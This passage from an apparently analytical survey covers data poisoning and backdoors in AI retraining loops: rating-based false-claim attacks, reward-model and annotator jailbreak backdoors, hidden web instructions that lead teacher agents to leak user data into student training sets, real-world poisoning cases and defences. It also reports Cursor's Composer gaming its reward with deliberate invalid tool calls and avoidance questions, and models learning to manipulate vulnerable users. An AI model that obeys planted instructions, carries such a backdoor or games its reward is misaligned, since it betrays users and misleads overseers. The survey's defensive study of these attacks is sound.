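Ratings record which answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first uses them to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts these preferences, and then trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Two newer methods don't need a reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, while Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only single answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

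Some products turn behaviour into rewards. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 if the programmer accepts the suggestion, −0.25 if he rejects it, and 0 if the model suggests nothing. If he accepts with probability $p$, a suggestion earns on average

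$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best by making only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance.

Finally, developers can record what is done by an agent, a language model that acts through tools such as a web browser. A record of one session, or *trace*, lists the agent's inputs and actions at each step. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues note in *Malice in Agentland* (2025) that developers increasingly have a powerful "teacher" model collect traces and then train a cheaper "student" model to imitate them, which saves paying people for demonstrations.

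### Who trains on user data by default

OpenAI trains ChatGPT further on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* confirms that data sharing is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts. OpenAI may use content including prompts, responses, images and files. By default, it doesn't train on data from business customers or its API, but these customers can choose to share feedback and other data.

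Anthropic also treats consumer and commercial accounts differently. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) introduced a setting that allows training on data from Free, Pro and Max accounts, including sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, but the change did not apply to commercial customers. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, notes that Anthropic had previously trained on this data only if users opted in, whereas from September 2025 they had to opt out. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* describes a July 2026 revision, also limited to consumer accounts, that adds details about longer tasks and connected apps.

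These policies show that an ordinary user's words may enter training, but not how many conversations the companies use or for which kind of training.

Cursor has published much more about its loop. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and in September 2025 the company needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar loop for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, with a new version as often as every five hours. Jain calls this unusual and says most other providers train on fixed datasets or use paid labellers, and release a new model every few months.

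### Selection and labelling without an annotator

The six conditions for an attack by submission still apply, but the annotator's job often falls to someone or something else:

| What users supply | Use in training | What replaces the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation text | Examples to imitate | Possibly nothing, if the model imitates the text as it stands |
| Ratings | Preferences | The user who gives the rating |
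| Accepted and rejected suggestions | Rewards | The user's behaviour |
| Agent sessions | Demonstrations | A judging model, or a check that the task succeeded |

An attacker may need only a consumer account with the default settings to get conversations into the pool of possible training data. It is harder to judge from outside which conversations the developer will then select. The developer might sample them at random, discard apparent spam, or have a model grade them. GitHub, for example, used language models to filter out ambiguous or low-signal samples when it trained the model behind its Copilot assistant's edit suggestions. The Double-Cross attacker instead had to submit ambiguous items, because active learning favours them.

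A user can rate an answer without anyone else agreeing with him, and he may be able to rate it dishonestly or report actions he didn't take. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open reconstruction of a Cursor-style loop, in which a plug-in on the user's machine reports whether he accepted each suggestion. The operator of such a system has to trust the user's machine for the reward.

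Honest users can still outvote an attacker. Suppose they would accept a certain bad suggestion 10% of the time, so that it earns −0.15 on average under the simplified reward. An attacker who always accepts it contributes 0.75. If he accounts for a share $q$ of the times the suggestion appears, its average reward is

$$0.75\,q - 0.15\,(1-q) = 0.9\,q - 0.15$$

which is positive once $q$ exceeds one sixth. He could never supply a sixth of the responses to a suggestion that appears in everyday code. But if the suggestion appears beside a pattern that only he uses, he supplies all of them. Honest users don't contradict a trigger they never see, just as honest adverts don't in the two-feature model. The calculation leaves out Cursor's real reward, which is more complicated, and the need for the model to make the bad suggestion in the first place.

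An attacker would probably have to keep submitting poisoned data to maintain a backdoor in a loop like Cursor's. The training method is valid only for suggestions made by the current version of the model, so old acceptances soon drop out of the training data. Jackson and colleagues also find the signal so noisy that training requires large batches, and each Composer cycle uses billions of tokens.

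The last condition, presenting an input to the finished model, can be easier to meet here than in advert screening. If an attacker wants a chatbot to repeat a false claim, other people will supply that input whenever they ask about the subject.

### Ratings that change the answer for everyone

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether someone could spread a false claim through ratings alone. Their attacker is submit-only because he can only choose prompts and rate the answers the model writes.

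The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then rates the false answers up and the true ones down. He uses a random choice because the model might never make the false claim unprompted. Ordering it to make the claim would be useless, since the model already follows that prompt and a thumbs-up would teach it nothing.

A small calculation shows why an even choice works best. Treat the two statements as the only possible answers, and let $p$ be the probability of the false one. A thumbs-up on the false answer pushes the model towards it in proportion to $1-p$, as in the logistic model, and the attacker gets to give one in a share $p$ of cases. A thumbs-down on the true answer pushes in the same direction in proportion to $p$, in the remaining $1-p$ of cases. The average push per rating is therefore

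$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p)$$

This is largest at $p = 0.5$, where it equals 0.5. For a claim that the model makes in one in 1,000 answers, it is about 0.002, so the attacker would need roughly 250 times as many ratings for the same initial effect.

Models followed the instruction fairly well. GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time, and two open models with 7 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 and Zephyr, gave it 47% and 68% of the time. Hillel and colleagues queried GPT-5 but trained only the open models.

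In the main experiments they used KTO to train Zephyr on 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 came from the simulated attacker and the rest from a public dataset. They then asked about the subject without the random-choice instruction, sometimes offering a true and a false answer and sometimes leaving the question open:

| What the attacker teaches | False or insecure answers, two choices | False or insecure answers, open questions |
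|---|---|---|
| An invented animal is real | 65%, up from 5% | No effect with up to 2,000 poisoned ratings out of 5,000 |
| False financial news | 80.7%, up from 34% | No effect with up to 2,000 poisoned ratings out of 5,000 |
| An insecure way of fetching data in code | 53% | 60% |

The attacker reached 65% only by adding the question he was targeting to the end of his prompt. Without this step, the figure was 51%. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

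Hillel and colleagues also varied the amount of ordinary feedback. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. They conclude that the number of poisoned ratings matters more than their share, as in the experiments where 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. They suggest that ordinary feedback does little to cancel the attacker's because it concerns other subjects.

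The attack was much less effective on open questions, which are closer to real use. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, only 16% of open answers repeated the false claims. When the researchers placed the false answers directly in the training data, without the random-choice prompt, the model repeated them in 93% of open answers. KTO can therefore teach a model a false fact, but the attacker struggles to make what the model learns from an artificial prompt carry over to ordinary questions.

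The coding result is more worrying because the insecure coding pattern did appear in open-ended work. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to strengthen something a model already does than to make it contradict what it has learned. The insecure code also performs the requested task, so an honest user might give it a thumbs-up too.

The attack was much weaker with DPO than with KTO, with reported rates of 11% for two-choice questions and 5% for open ones, although the paper calls the results comparable. The paper claims that a "single unprivileged user" can change a model for everyone. One person could submit 200 ratings, but in the experiments all of them reached training. The researchers also simulated the attacker's records instead of collecting them through a live service, and they didn't test a production system. They reported the problem to major developers.

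These attacks trained the model to produce a false claim or unwanted behavior without a hidden trigger, so an operator could find it by asking the right ordinary question.

### Prompts that fool a reward model

If a reward model scores the answers, an attacker can't rate them himself, but he can look for the reward model's mistakes. *The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who supplies only prompts and doesn't know the target model's internals. He either picks prompts that draw toxic answers the reward model scores highly, or adds an optimised opening to a prompt to steer the answer. Training then rewards toxic answers when a chosen trigger word appears. When 1% of the prompts were poisoned, the trigger word made the model's toxicity score up to twice as high.

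This attacker creates a real backdoor with only a user's access. However, "up to twice" is the largest effect, and twice a low score may still be low. Chen and colleagues infer that covert compromise is possibly inevitable wherever developers train on users' prompts. That conclusion is far too broad, because the experiment used training data seeded with attack prompts and did not test a company's live chatbot.

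In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) give their attacker more access. The attacker is an annotator who writes harmful requests containing a trigger and marks the more harmful answer as better. The reward model learns to prefer harmful answers when the trigger is present. The developer then reuses the prompts for reinforcement learning, which teaches the language model to give such answers. The trigger is meant to work with any request. For example, a 13-billion-parameter research model trained with 5% poisoned data agreed to provide a senator's home address.

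An annotator in a small team might supply 5% of the preferences, but a chatbot user almost certainly couldn't. The user would also have to get the model to produce a harmful answer before he could rate it highly.

Other studies of preference data also assume the attacker controls the labels. In *RLHFPoison* (2023), the attacker is an annotator who reverses some of the rankings. *PoisonBench* (2024) tested 21 models and found that larger ones were not inherently more resistant and that the attack's effect grew log-linearly with the poisoned share of the data. Results like this don't show whether an attacker needs a fixed share or a fixed number of poisoned examples, because the two rise together unless researchers also vary the amount of honest data, as Hillel and colleagues did.

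### Feedback loops that go wrong without an attacker

Training on feedback can produce something like a backdoor even if nobody intends it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) examines models trained on feedback from users, a small minority of whom reward harmful behaviour such as encouragement of their self-destructive tendencies. The models can learn to recognise these users and behave harmfully only towards them. The paper compares this to a backdoor, with cues about the user acting as the trigger. This suggests that a model trained on feedback can learn a rule that applies to very few conversations and that standard evaluations may miss.

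*Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes how honest ratings can teach a model a bias. Suppose a model's best answers also tend to promote a certain brand. Raters prefer those answers for their quality, but the reward model learns to favour the brand as well, and reinforcement learning then makes the model mention it more often. This resembles clean-label poisoning, since every rating may be right and the model still learns from a feature unrelated to quality. But the link between quality and the brand comes from the model's own answers. An outsider would first have to create such a link, and this mechanism does not show that they could do so through prompts.

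Cursor's agent, Composer, exploited a rule for selecting its training examples. The training loop originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples never earned a negative reward. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, Composer began asking more clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, since it got no penalty for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

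They argue that such tricks are harder to get away with among real users than in a simulated test, because people complain when the agent stops being useful. This protection would be weak against a behaviour that appears only with a rare trigger, since few users would encounter it and complain. Their account covers a model that games its reward, not users who try to corrupt the model.

### Prompt injection, retrieval and memory

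Attackers can also change a language model's behaviour without any training. In *prompt injection*, they plant instructions in a web page, email or other text that the model reads while it works. In *poisoned retrieval*, they plant a false document in a collection that the model searches. If an agent keeps notes from earlier sessions, they can try to add a malicious entry to them.

All three change the model's input but not its parameters $\theta$, so, unlike a backdoor learned in training, they stop working once the operator deletes the page, document or note.

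*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, notes that a backdoored model, adapter, skill, memory entry or workflow can lie dormant until a particular prompt or situation occurs. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters added to a model, and a skill is a stored package of instructions and scripts. Of the five, only the model and the adapter contain trained parameters. An agent that "improves itself" by writing new skills or notes is not retraining its model, so an operator can remove a poisoned skill without changing $\theta$.

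An operator can tell the two apart by starting a fresh session with the same model and no stored notes or retrieved documents. If the unwanted behaviour occurs whenever the trigger is typed in, the cause is probably in the parameters. But a model may obey the trigger text simply because it reads like an instruction, so the operator should also try the trigger on a version of the model from before the suspect training.

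### Web pages that enter an agent's training data

Prompt injection can become data poisoning if a developer trains on a session in which the injection worked. Boisvert and colleagues call this environment poisoning. Their attacker controls only a web page or tool that a teacher agent happens to use while collecting traces, and has no access to the dataset or training system.

For web browsing, they followed an existing method of collecting traces without human supervision:

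1. Hundreds of explorer agents with different personalities, all based on the same 70-billion-parameter model, browse websites.
2. After every four steps, a second agent reads a summary of what an explorer has done and writes a goal to match.
3. A third agent judges whether the session makes sense as an attempt at that goal, and only sessions with high scores enter the dataset.
4. The student model trains on them.

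The attacker's page contains instructions, hidden from human visitors, for the agent to send information about its user's task to an outside server. If an explorer obeys and the session passes both checks, the student is trained on a demonstration of the leak. Writing the goal afterwards may help the attacker, because the second agent could write one that makes an odd action look intended.

They ran a similar test with an agent that handles customer requests through tools, one of which returned the planted instructions. In both tests, the planted text also served as the trigger, and the researchers showed it to the student again after training:

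| | Customer service (τ-Bench) | Web browsing (WebArena) |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples in training | 200 of 4,000 | 1,242 of 54,000 |
| Student leaks data, before training | 17% | 41% |
| Student leaks data, after training | 100% | 92% |
| Tasks completed, before training | 22.6% | 0.6% |
| Tasks completed, after training | 43.8% | 16.3% |

The first two leak rates measure ordinary prompt injection. Training on the teacher's mistakes made the student far more likely to obey injected instructions. Some of the increase could come from the trained student being better at using tools in general, since the baseline is a student with no training on such tasks. An operator looking at completed tasks would see a much better model.

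In this design the attacker is close to submit-only, much like the buyer of an expired domain, but he also needs luck or scale to poison enough examples. Boisvert and colleagues set how often the explorers met poisoned content. If the explorers roamed the open web, 2.3% of the examples would be a lot for the owner of one website to poison. Boisvert and colleagues mention an attacker with a large pool of sites. The attack also fails if the teacher ignores the planted instructions. All the experiments used simulated environments and open models, and none involved a live system.

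The earlier Double-Cross attack and the poisoning of web datasets through Wikipedia edits didn't need direct access to the training pipeline, though Boisvert and colleagues write that all earlier work assumed it. Their new contribution is an attack through an agent's own actions, in which the teacher turns the attacker's text into a demonstration.

Another experiment tested how few poisoned examples a student model needs to learn a backdoor. This attacker had more access and could supply finished traces, including the malicious actions. In customer service, 40 poisoned examples had no effect, 80 produced a 1% success rate and 100 produced 97%. In web browsing, the backdoor first appeared at 225 examples and worked 99% of the time at 454. Because this attacker is a data supplier, the results measure how readily the student learns the backdoor, not how easily an outsider could place the examples.

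The trigger's wording also affected the attack's success rate. At a 5% poison rate, a trigger resembling ordinary accessibility text worked 98.2% of the time, while a string of random-looking identifiers of similar length worked 8.4% of the time.

*Chain-of-Trigger* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent to misbehave only after it has seen several triggers in the right order. The attacker is a supplier who controls the entire training set and training process, so the result is only weak evidence about attacks by outsiders.

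Boisvert and colleagues found that further training on clean examples barely affected their backdoors. They tested customer-service and browsing models first trained with 50% and 25% poisoned data. After the clean training, the attack's success rate was still above 90% in customer service and 100% in browsing. By contrast, fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples almost eliminated a backdoor in the language-model experiments described earlier. The much heavier poisoning used by Boisvert and colleagues may explain some of the difference.

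They also tried reinforcement learning on a customer-service model poisoned at 5%, using 200 clean tasks and a reward for completing them. After three passes through the tasks, the share it completed rose from 35% to 45%, while the backdoor's success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared during this training. Even if it had, the reward might not have discouraged the agent from leaking the user's data, because it can do so and still complete the task.

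## Recorded attempts outside the laboratory

Researchers planted every backdoor described so far, and none reached a model in public use. But people have also tried to corrupt the training data of real services. Comparing each attempt with the advert example depends on whether the attacker could only submit data, whether the model learned from that data, whether there was a trigger, and how good the evidence is.

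### Tay and the Gmail spam filter

In March 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that anyone could message through Twitter and two other services. CNN (2016) reported that in less than a day Tay was praising Hitler and abusing feminists. The users responsible were outsiders who could send Tay messages but had no other access to the system.

It is less clear what Tay learned. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes a complete poisoning attack in which users fed Tay racist language, Tay trained on those conversations, and it began to repeat the language unprompted to innocent users. But users could also tell Tay to "repeat after me", and it would post whatever they typed next, so posts of that kind are not evidence of learning. Some learning is plausible, since CNN describes Tay as picking up new language from the people it talked to. Separating learning from repetition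 would require comparing Tay's answers to the same neutral messages before and after the attack.

"Repeat after me" was a command built into the bot, not a trigger it had learned from poisoned data, even though the fixed phrase brought out the bad behaviour.

The evidence of intent is much better for Gmail. In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), Elie Bursztein of Google writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" to mislead the filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. The spammers needed only email accounts, though presumably many. Unlike the advertiser, they also supplied the labels, so they could mislabel emails and didn't need clean-label poisoning. They used no trigger, since they wanted to shift the filter's general boundary between spam and legitimate mail.

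Bursztein gives no figure for how much the attempts changed the filter, if at all. His account is good first-hand evidence that criminals try to poison retraining loops, but not that they succeed. The repeated attempts could mean that earlier ones had worked, or just that trying takes little effort.

In 2017, 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the CNN app's ranking, which he also counts as poisoning. Bad ratings can do this by reducing an app's average score, even if no model learns from them.

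### Mutant ransomware on VirusTotal

VirusTotal is a website where anyone can upload a suspicious file and have many antivirus engines scan it. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Someone had uploaded many samples to VirusTotal in a short time. The samples all had the same compile time, and their code was 74% to 98% similar. The researchers found that the uploader had run an existing program through a tool that rewrites code to produce many variants. Some of the variants wouldn't run, but antivirus products still classified them as the ransomware. PromptRiskDB, which republishes ATLAS data, dates the case to 2020.

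AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, files the case under "ingest poisoning". One version of the case description, *added VirusTotal case-study*, claims that the samples poisoned the dataset that models use to recognise this family. The observations don't establish this, because the engines could have matched the variants to existing data on the original, and nobody reports comparing a detector before and after retraining. The uploader's aim is also unknown, since someone who only wanted to see whether rewritten ransomware could get past the scanners would have left the same traces.

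Even if detectors did train on these files, the result would differ from the laboratory attacks on malware feeds, because the files were labeled *ransomware*, not *harmless*. The detectors would probably raise more false alarms.

### Propaganda in search results and in training data

The Pravda network is a collection of pro-Kremlin websites that republish Russian propaganda. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, put the network's 2024 output at 3.6 million articles. According to Gizmodo, NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers, and that seven of them cited Pravda articles.

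A citation suggests that the chatbot found the article through a web search while answering, not in training. NewsGuard itself wrote of "infiltrating the retrieved data", but Meduza (2025) quotes the passage under a headline about training data. Confusing retrieval with training is common. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who published an invented ranking of hot-dog-eating reporters, with himself first, and found leading chatbots repeating it less than 24 hours later. Developers of large chatbots usually take far longer than that to train and release a new version, so the chatbots almost certainly found the page by searching.

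The case that looks most like a public backdoor also depended on search. In early 2025 a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator used an 11-word prompt to make Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max produce obscene lyrics, and claimed to have seeded the necessary instructions on the web months before. The model had fetched the instructions with its search tool, and a threat researcher interviewed by The Stack classed the attack as indirect prompt injection, though some observers called it training-data poisoning.

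Researchers also dispute how often chatbots repeat Pravda's claims. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed audit, put 13 prompts to four chatbots in April 2025 and collected 416 answers. Of these, 5% supported a false claim and 8% referred to Pravda sites, nearly always in response to narrow questions that reputable sources hadn't covered. The audit attributes the references to these gaps and criticises NewsGuard for using obscure prompts and for mixing claims that chatbots repeated with claims they flagged as disinformation. The sample is small, and because the chatbots could search the web, the low rate doesn't measure what the models had learned in training.

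DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that by November 2025, Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, held about 40,000 pages from the English-language Pravda site, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab couldn't test whether a model had learned from them. Its method is to give a model the opening sentence of an article and see whether it reproduces the rest, which works best on a large model without chat training. The model DFRLab used, Llama 3.1 405B, has a knowledge cut-off of December 2023, before most of the Pravda pages existed.

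The same test on older propaganda gave mixed results. The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. But DFRLab couldn't get it to reproduce anything from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. Archiving thousands of pages therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will memorise any of them. DFRLab still predicts that the Pravda material will "almost certainly" skew future models, but its own results don't justify that prediction.

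There is better evidence that state-controlled news has affected commercial models through training. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *State media control influences large language models* that 1.64% of the documents in the Chinese part of an open training corpus closely matched news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Commercial models could complete between 3% and almost 10% of distinctive phrases from such news. The researchers also trained a 13-billion-parameter open model further on 6,400 scripted articles. After this training, almost 80% of its answers to questions in Chinese about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's.

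Waight and colleagues concede that no single result is decisive, and they believe the influence on commercial models has so far been unintentional. This influence also involves no hidden trigger, since anyone can observe the effect by asking a political question in Chinese. A government that scripts the news in many newspapers also has far more influence over the web than an ordinary user.

### Campaigns to spoil training data

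Some opponents of AI poison data openly. Nightshade, a tool for artists, makes small changes to an image before its owner posts it, so that a model trained on enough such images responds wrongly to an ordinary prompt. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that people downloaded it 250,000 times within five days of its release. In its developers' tests, fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt the response of the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to a prompt. Later research found that such protections weaken when the people training the model adapt to them, or just enlarge the images first. The download count doesn't measure how many altered images reached training, and there is no public evidence that Nightshade has damaged a company's model.

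In January 2026, Futurism reported the launch of Poison Fountain, which supplies normal-looking text and code with deliberate errors for web crawlers to collect. The project's anonymous members reportedly work for large American AI companies. If so, they may have access that outsiders lack, but the project only needs websites that crawlers visit. Other activists run "tarpits", which trap crawlers in endless mazes of generated pages.

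Zhang, Jiang and colleagues traced the output of Poison Fountain and two tarpits, and found 564 distinct documents in Common Crawl and one tarpit page in FineWeb, a published dataset for training language models. They also ran samples through public filters. About two thirds of Poison Fountain's code samples contained invented facts, broken logic or similar faults, but 93.6% passed a filter for code, compared with 95.0% of real code. Only 16.4% of the tarpit text passed at first, but a small change in punctuation raised the figure to 91.9%. The filters apparently test a document's form and not its correctness, though commercial developers may use stricter ones.

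The count of 564 documents doesn't suggest that Poison Fountain has planted a backdoor, even though it is more than twice the 250 that did so in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Those 250 all paired one trigger phrase with one behaviour, whereas miscellaneous errors and generated filler give a model no single pattern to learn. According to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, poisoning a commercial chatbot will probably be difficult because companies filter and review their data. The article names no model that the movement has harmed. Poisoning is also a minor activity among these groups. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues identified 3,312 actions against AI in Reddit posts, of which 4.6% involved poisoning.

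### No public case of a planted backdoor

None of these cases shows an outsider planting a triggered backdoor in a production retraining loop only by submitting data, and no other public case is known.

| Case | Attacker only submitted data | Model learned from it | Trigger | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Yes | Plausible, but mixed with repetition | No | Public posts, no before-and-after test |
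| Gmail | Yes, including false labels | Unknown | No | First-hand account from the operator |
| VirusTotal | Apparently | Unknown | None reported | Second-hand summaries of McAfee's findings |
| Pravda network | Yes, by publishing | Unknown; citations point to retrieval | No | Audits of chatbots and of a web archive |
| Nightshade | Yes, by publishing | Only in researchers' tests | No, ordinary prompts | Downloads and laboratory results |
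| Poison Fountain and tarpits | Yes, by publishing | Unknown | No | Documents traced to training datasets |

One explanation is that such attacks are rare because they are hard or not worth the trouble. A spammer who can label his own mail has no reason to construct correctly labelled examples. A malware author can instead pay for help evading detection from underground services, which Bursztein describes as testing malicious files against every antivirus product and disguising them, with a warranty. A propagandist whose page can appear in chatbot answers the next day has little reason to wait for a training run that may discard it. Google combines several classifiers in Gmail with a system that scores senders' reputations, so a spammer who planted a backdoor in one classifier would still have to get past the rest.

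Difficulty is a less convincing explanation for web text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimate how often text that an outsider adds to a web page as a comment would reach a training corpus. They found comment sections on 3.4% of crawled pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of a page to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters:

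$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents. Nearly all of those would be pages without comments, and if the attacker skipped them, he would have to leave only about 6,300 comments, which a program could do. This assumes that the crawler visits every page he chooses and that no moderator deletes anything. The simulated comments were also far shorter, at 38 words on average, than the documents in the 250-document experiments, so he might need many more comments.

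The other explanation is that backdoors exist but nobody has noticed them. All the cases in the table were conspicuous. Tay posted its abuse in public, spammers sent false reports in bulk, the ransomware samples arrived in a sudden wave, and the activists advertise what they do. In a clean-label backdoor attack, the poisoned examples would be correctly labelled and the model's accuracy would look normal. When the attacker used the backdoor, the operator would see one more forbidden advert that got through, and might never check the training data for a cause. An operator who did find the cause might prefer not to publish it.

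How much the lack of cases counts as evidence depends on how likely a backdoor is to become public. If there have been $N$ working backdoors and each had an independent chance $d$ of coming to light, the probability that none has done so is

$$(1-d)^N$$

If outsiders had planted 50 backdoors and each had a 10% chance of becoming public, the probability of no publicly known cases would be about 0.5%, so the lack of known cases would be strong evidence against that many attacks. If each had a 1% chance, the probability would be about 61%, and the lack of known cases would be very weak evidence. With only five backdoors, the probability would be 59% even if each had a 10% chance of becoming public.

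Nobody knows the real value of $d$, but it probably rises with use. An advertiser who put the same trigger on thousands of forbidden adverts would draw complaints, and reviewers could find the pattern shared by the adverts they removed. Selling the trigger to other advertisers would expose it further. The absence of recorded cases is therefore fairly good evidence that criminals aren't using such backdoors on a large scale, but only weak evidence that nobody is using a few of them sparingly.

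## Defences at each step from submission to use

An outsider's backdoor has to get through admission, selection, labelling and training, and then last until the attacker uses it. An operator can stop the attack at any one of these points. Every defence has a drawback, usually that it loses honest data, makes the model less accurate or slows its learning about new kinds of violation.

### Limits on what one account can contribute

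A platform can cap how many adverts each account supplies to a training round. In the main Double-Cross experiments, up to 778 triggered images reached training in one round. With a cap of five, an attacker would need 156 accounts to match that, but only five accounts for an attack that needs 25 images, like the one by Zeng and colleagues.

The cap on each advertiser's submissions can apply only to training, so a retailer with 10,000 honest adverts can still publish them all. The training set then no longer resembles the platform's real traffic, because the retailer's adverts have no more weight in it than a corner shop's.

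A cap works better when accounts are harder to open. If opening one takes only an email address, a program can open 156. Requiring proof of a business identity makes this harder, though an attacker may be able to buy or borrow identities. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, point out that one attacker can pose as many users and that anyone can keep posting more poisoned material on the web. They therefore distrust defences that work only below a certain number of poisoned items, especially since that number is often no more than 0.1% of the dataset.

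Records of where items came from are probably more useful after an attack than before it. If the operator stores the account and upload date with every labelled advert, it can use one poisoned advert to find the others from the same account, and perhaps to find accounts that share its payment details. Without those records, the operator has to search the whole training set.

### Unusual items and random selection

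An operator might try to filter out strange-looking uploads before training. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues explain that, in a retraining loop, this filter removes many of the items that active learning is meant to find, because both look for items the current model can't handle. For example, an honest advert for a new kind of product and an advert with a Double-Cross trigger may both have a small margin.

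Suppose the loop labels adverts with margins below 0.3, and a filter discards those below 0.1 as suspicious. The operator loses the honest adverts closest to the boundary, which the model most needs to learn from. An attacker who can see the confidences can tune his trigger for a margin of 0.2. A filter could check something other than uncertainty, such as unusual combinations of features, but nearly all the files poisoned with Severi and colleagues' blended trigger passed a test of that kind.

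Random selection avoids the conflict by ignoring uncertainty. If a platform receives a million honest adverts a month and labels 10,000 uploads at random, an attacker has to send about 84,000 adverts to get 778 of them labelled. With an uncertainty threshold, the attacker might need to send fewer than a thousand. Random selection also made the attack by Zhi and colleagues much weaker on CIFAR-10.

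But under random selection, the attacker also no longer has to confuse the model, so he can choose whichever trigger it learns most easily. If the attack needs 25 labelled images, he has to upload only about 2,500. On images of house numbers, the attack by Zhi and colleagues worked well even under random selection.

Random selection can work very badly when forbidden items are rare. If one advert in 1,000 is forbidden, 10,000 random adverts contain about ten forbidden ones, too few to teach a classifier much, so Google's team, described earlier, searched for borderline pairs instead. A platform could choose half of the items at random and half by uncertainty, but an attacker can still aim for the uncertain half.

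The operator can use the random half as a baseline. If a group of accounts supplies 0.1% of the random sample but 8% of the uncertain one, someone may be tuning uploads to get selected. An attacker can hide this by spreading uploads over many unconnected accounts.

### Warning the annotators

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues suggest training annotators to spot triggers, since the pattern in one of their images is visible when a person zooms in. But it is hard to tell annotators what to look for, because an attacker can change how the pattern looks.

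Other evidence suggests that a warning would achieve little. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test in which 48 professional annotators inspected poisoned data from 16 attacks. The annotators missed over 86% of the examples in which the attacker had altered the image and kept the correct label, a result close to chance.

False alarms make this worse. Suppose 100 of 100,000 labelled adverts are poisoned, and warned annotators flag 14% of the poisoned ones and 10% (a made-up figure) of the honest ones. They flag 14 poisoned adverts and 9,990 honest ones, so a reviewer has to check about 700 flagged adverts for each poisoned one. Having several annotators vote on the label doesn't help either, because the poisoned adverts are labelled correctly.

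A computer has a better chance of finding the pattern if it can examine many suspicious images together. Averaging 400 unrelated images shrinks the random differences between them about twentyfold, but a pattern added to all of them stays at full strength. The operator first needs a group of images to suspect, such as those from one account. Honest adverts from one company also share logos and backgrounds, so a common pattern isn't proof of an attack.

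### Training the model to ignore faint changes

Robust training teaches a classifier to give the same answer when an image changes slightly. For each training image, it looks for the small change $\delta$ that raises the loss most, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the changed image:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

Robust training is meant to make the model rely on visible objects instead of faint patterns. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues took a published CIFAR-10 model trained this way, with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, and kept using robust training in every round of their emulated loop. They also searched for attack settings that suited this model.

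Against robust training, Double-Cross succeeded 15.5% of the time with a weaker trigger and 23.2% with a stronger one. Without that defence, it averaged about 68% over the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The comparison is rough because the test with the stronger trigger ran for only 20 rounds instead of 50. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues expect more computing would have added 1 to 10 percentage points.

The value of this drop depends on what happens when the attack fails. Suppose a platform closes an account as soon as it blocks a forbidden advert. At a success rate of 68%, an attacker needs about 1.5 accounts on average to get a first advert through. At 23.2% he needs about four, and at 15.5% between six and seven. Robust training would therefore make him use roughly three to four times as many accounts, which might deter a spammer with thin profits but not someone determined to publish a few adverts.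 If the platform doesn't penalise failed attempts, he can keep trying.

Robust training also makes the classifier less accurate for everybody. The CIFAR-10 models had these accuracies on ordinary images:

| $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 95% |
| 0.25 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 90% |
| 1.0 | 81% |

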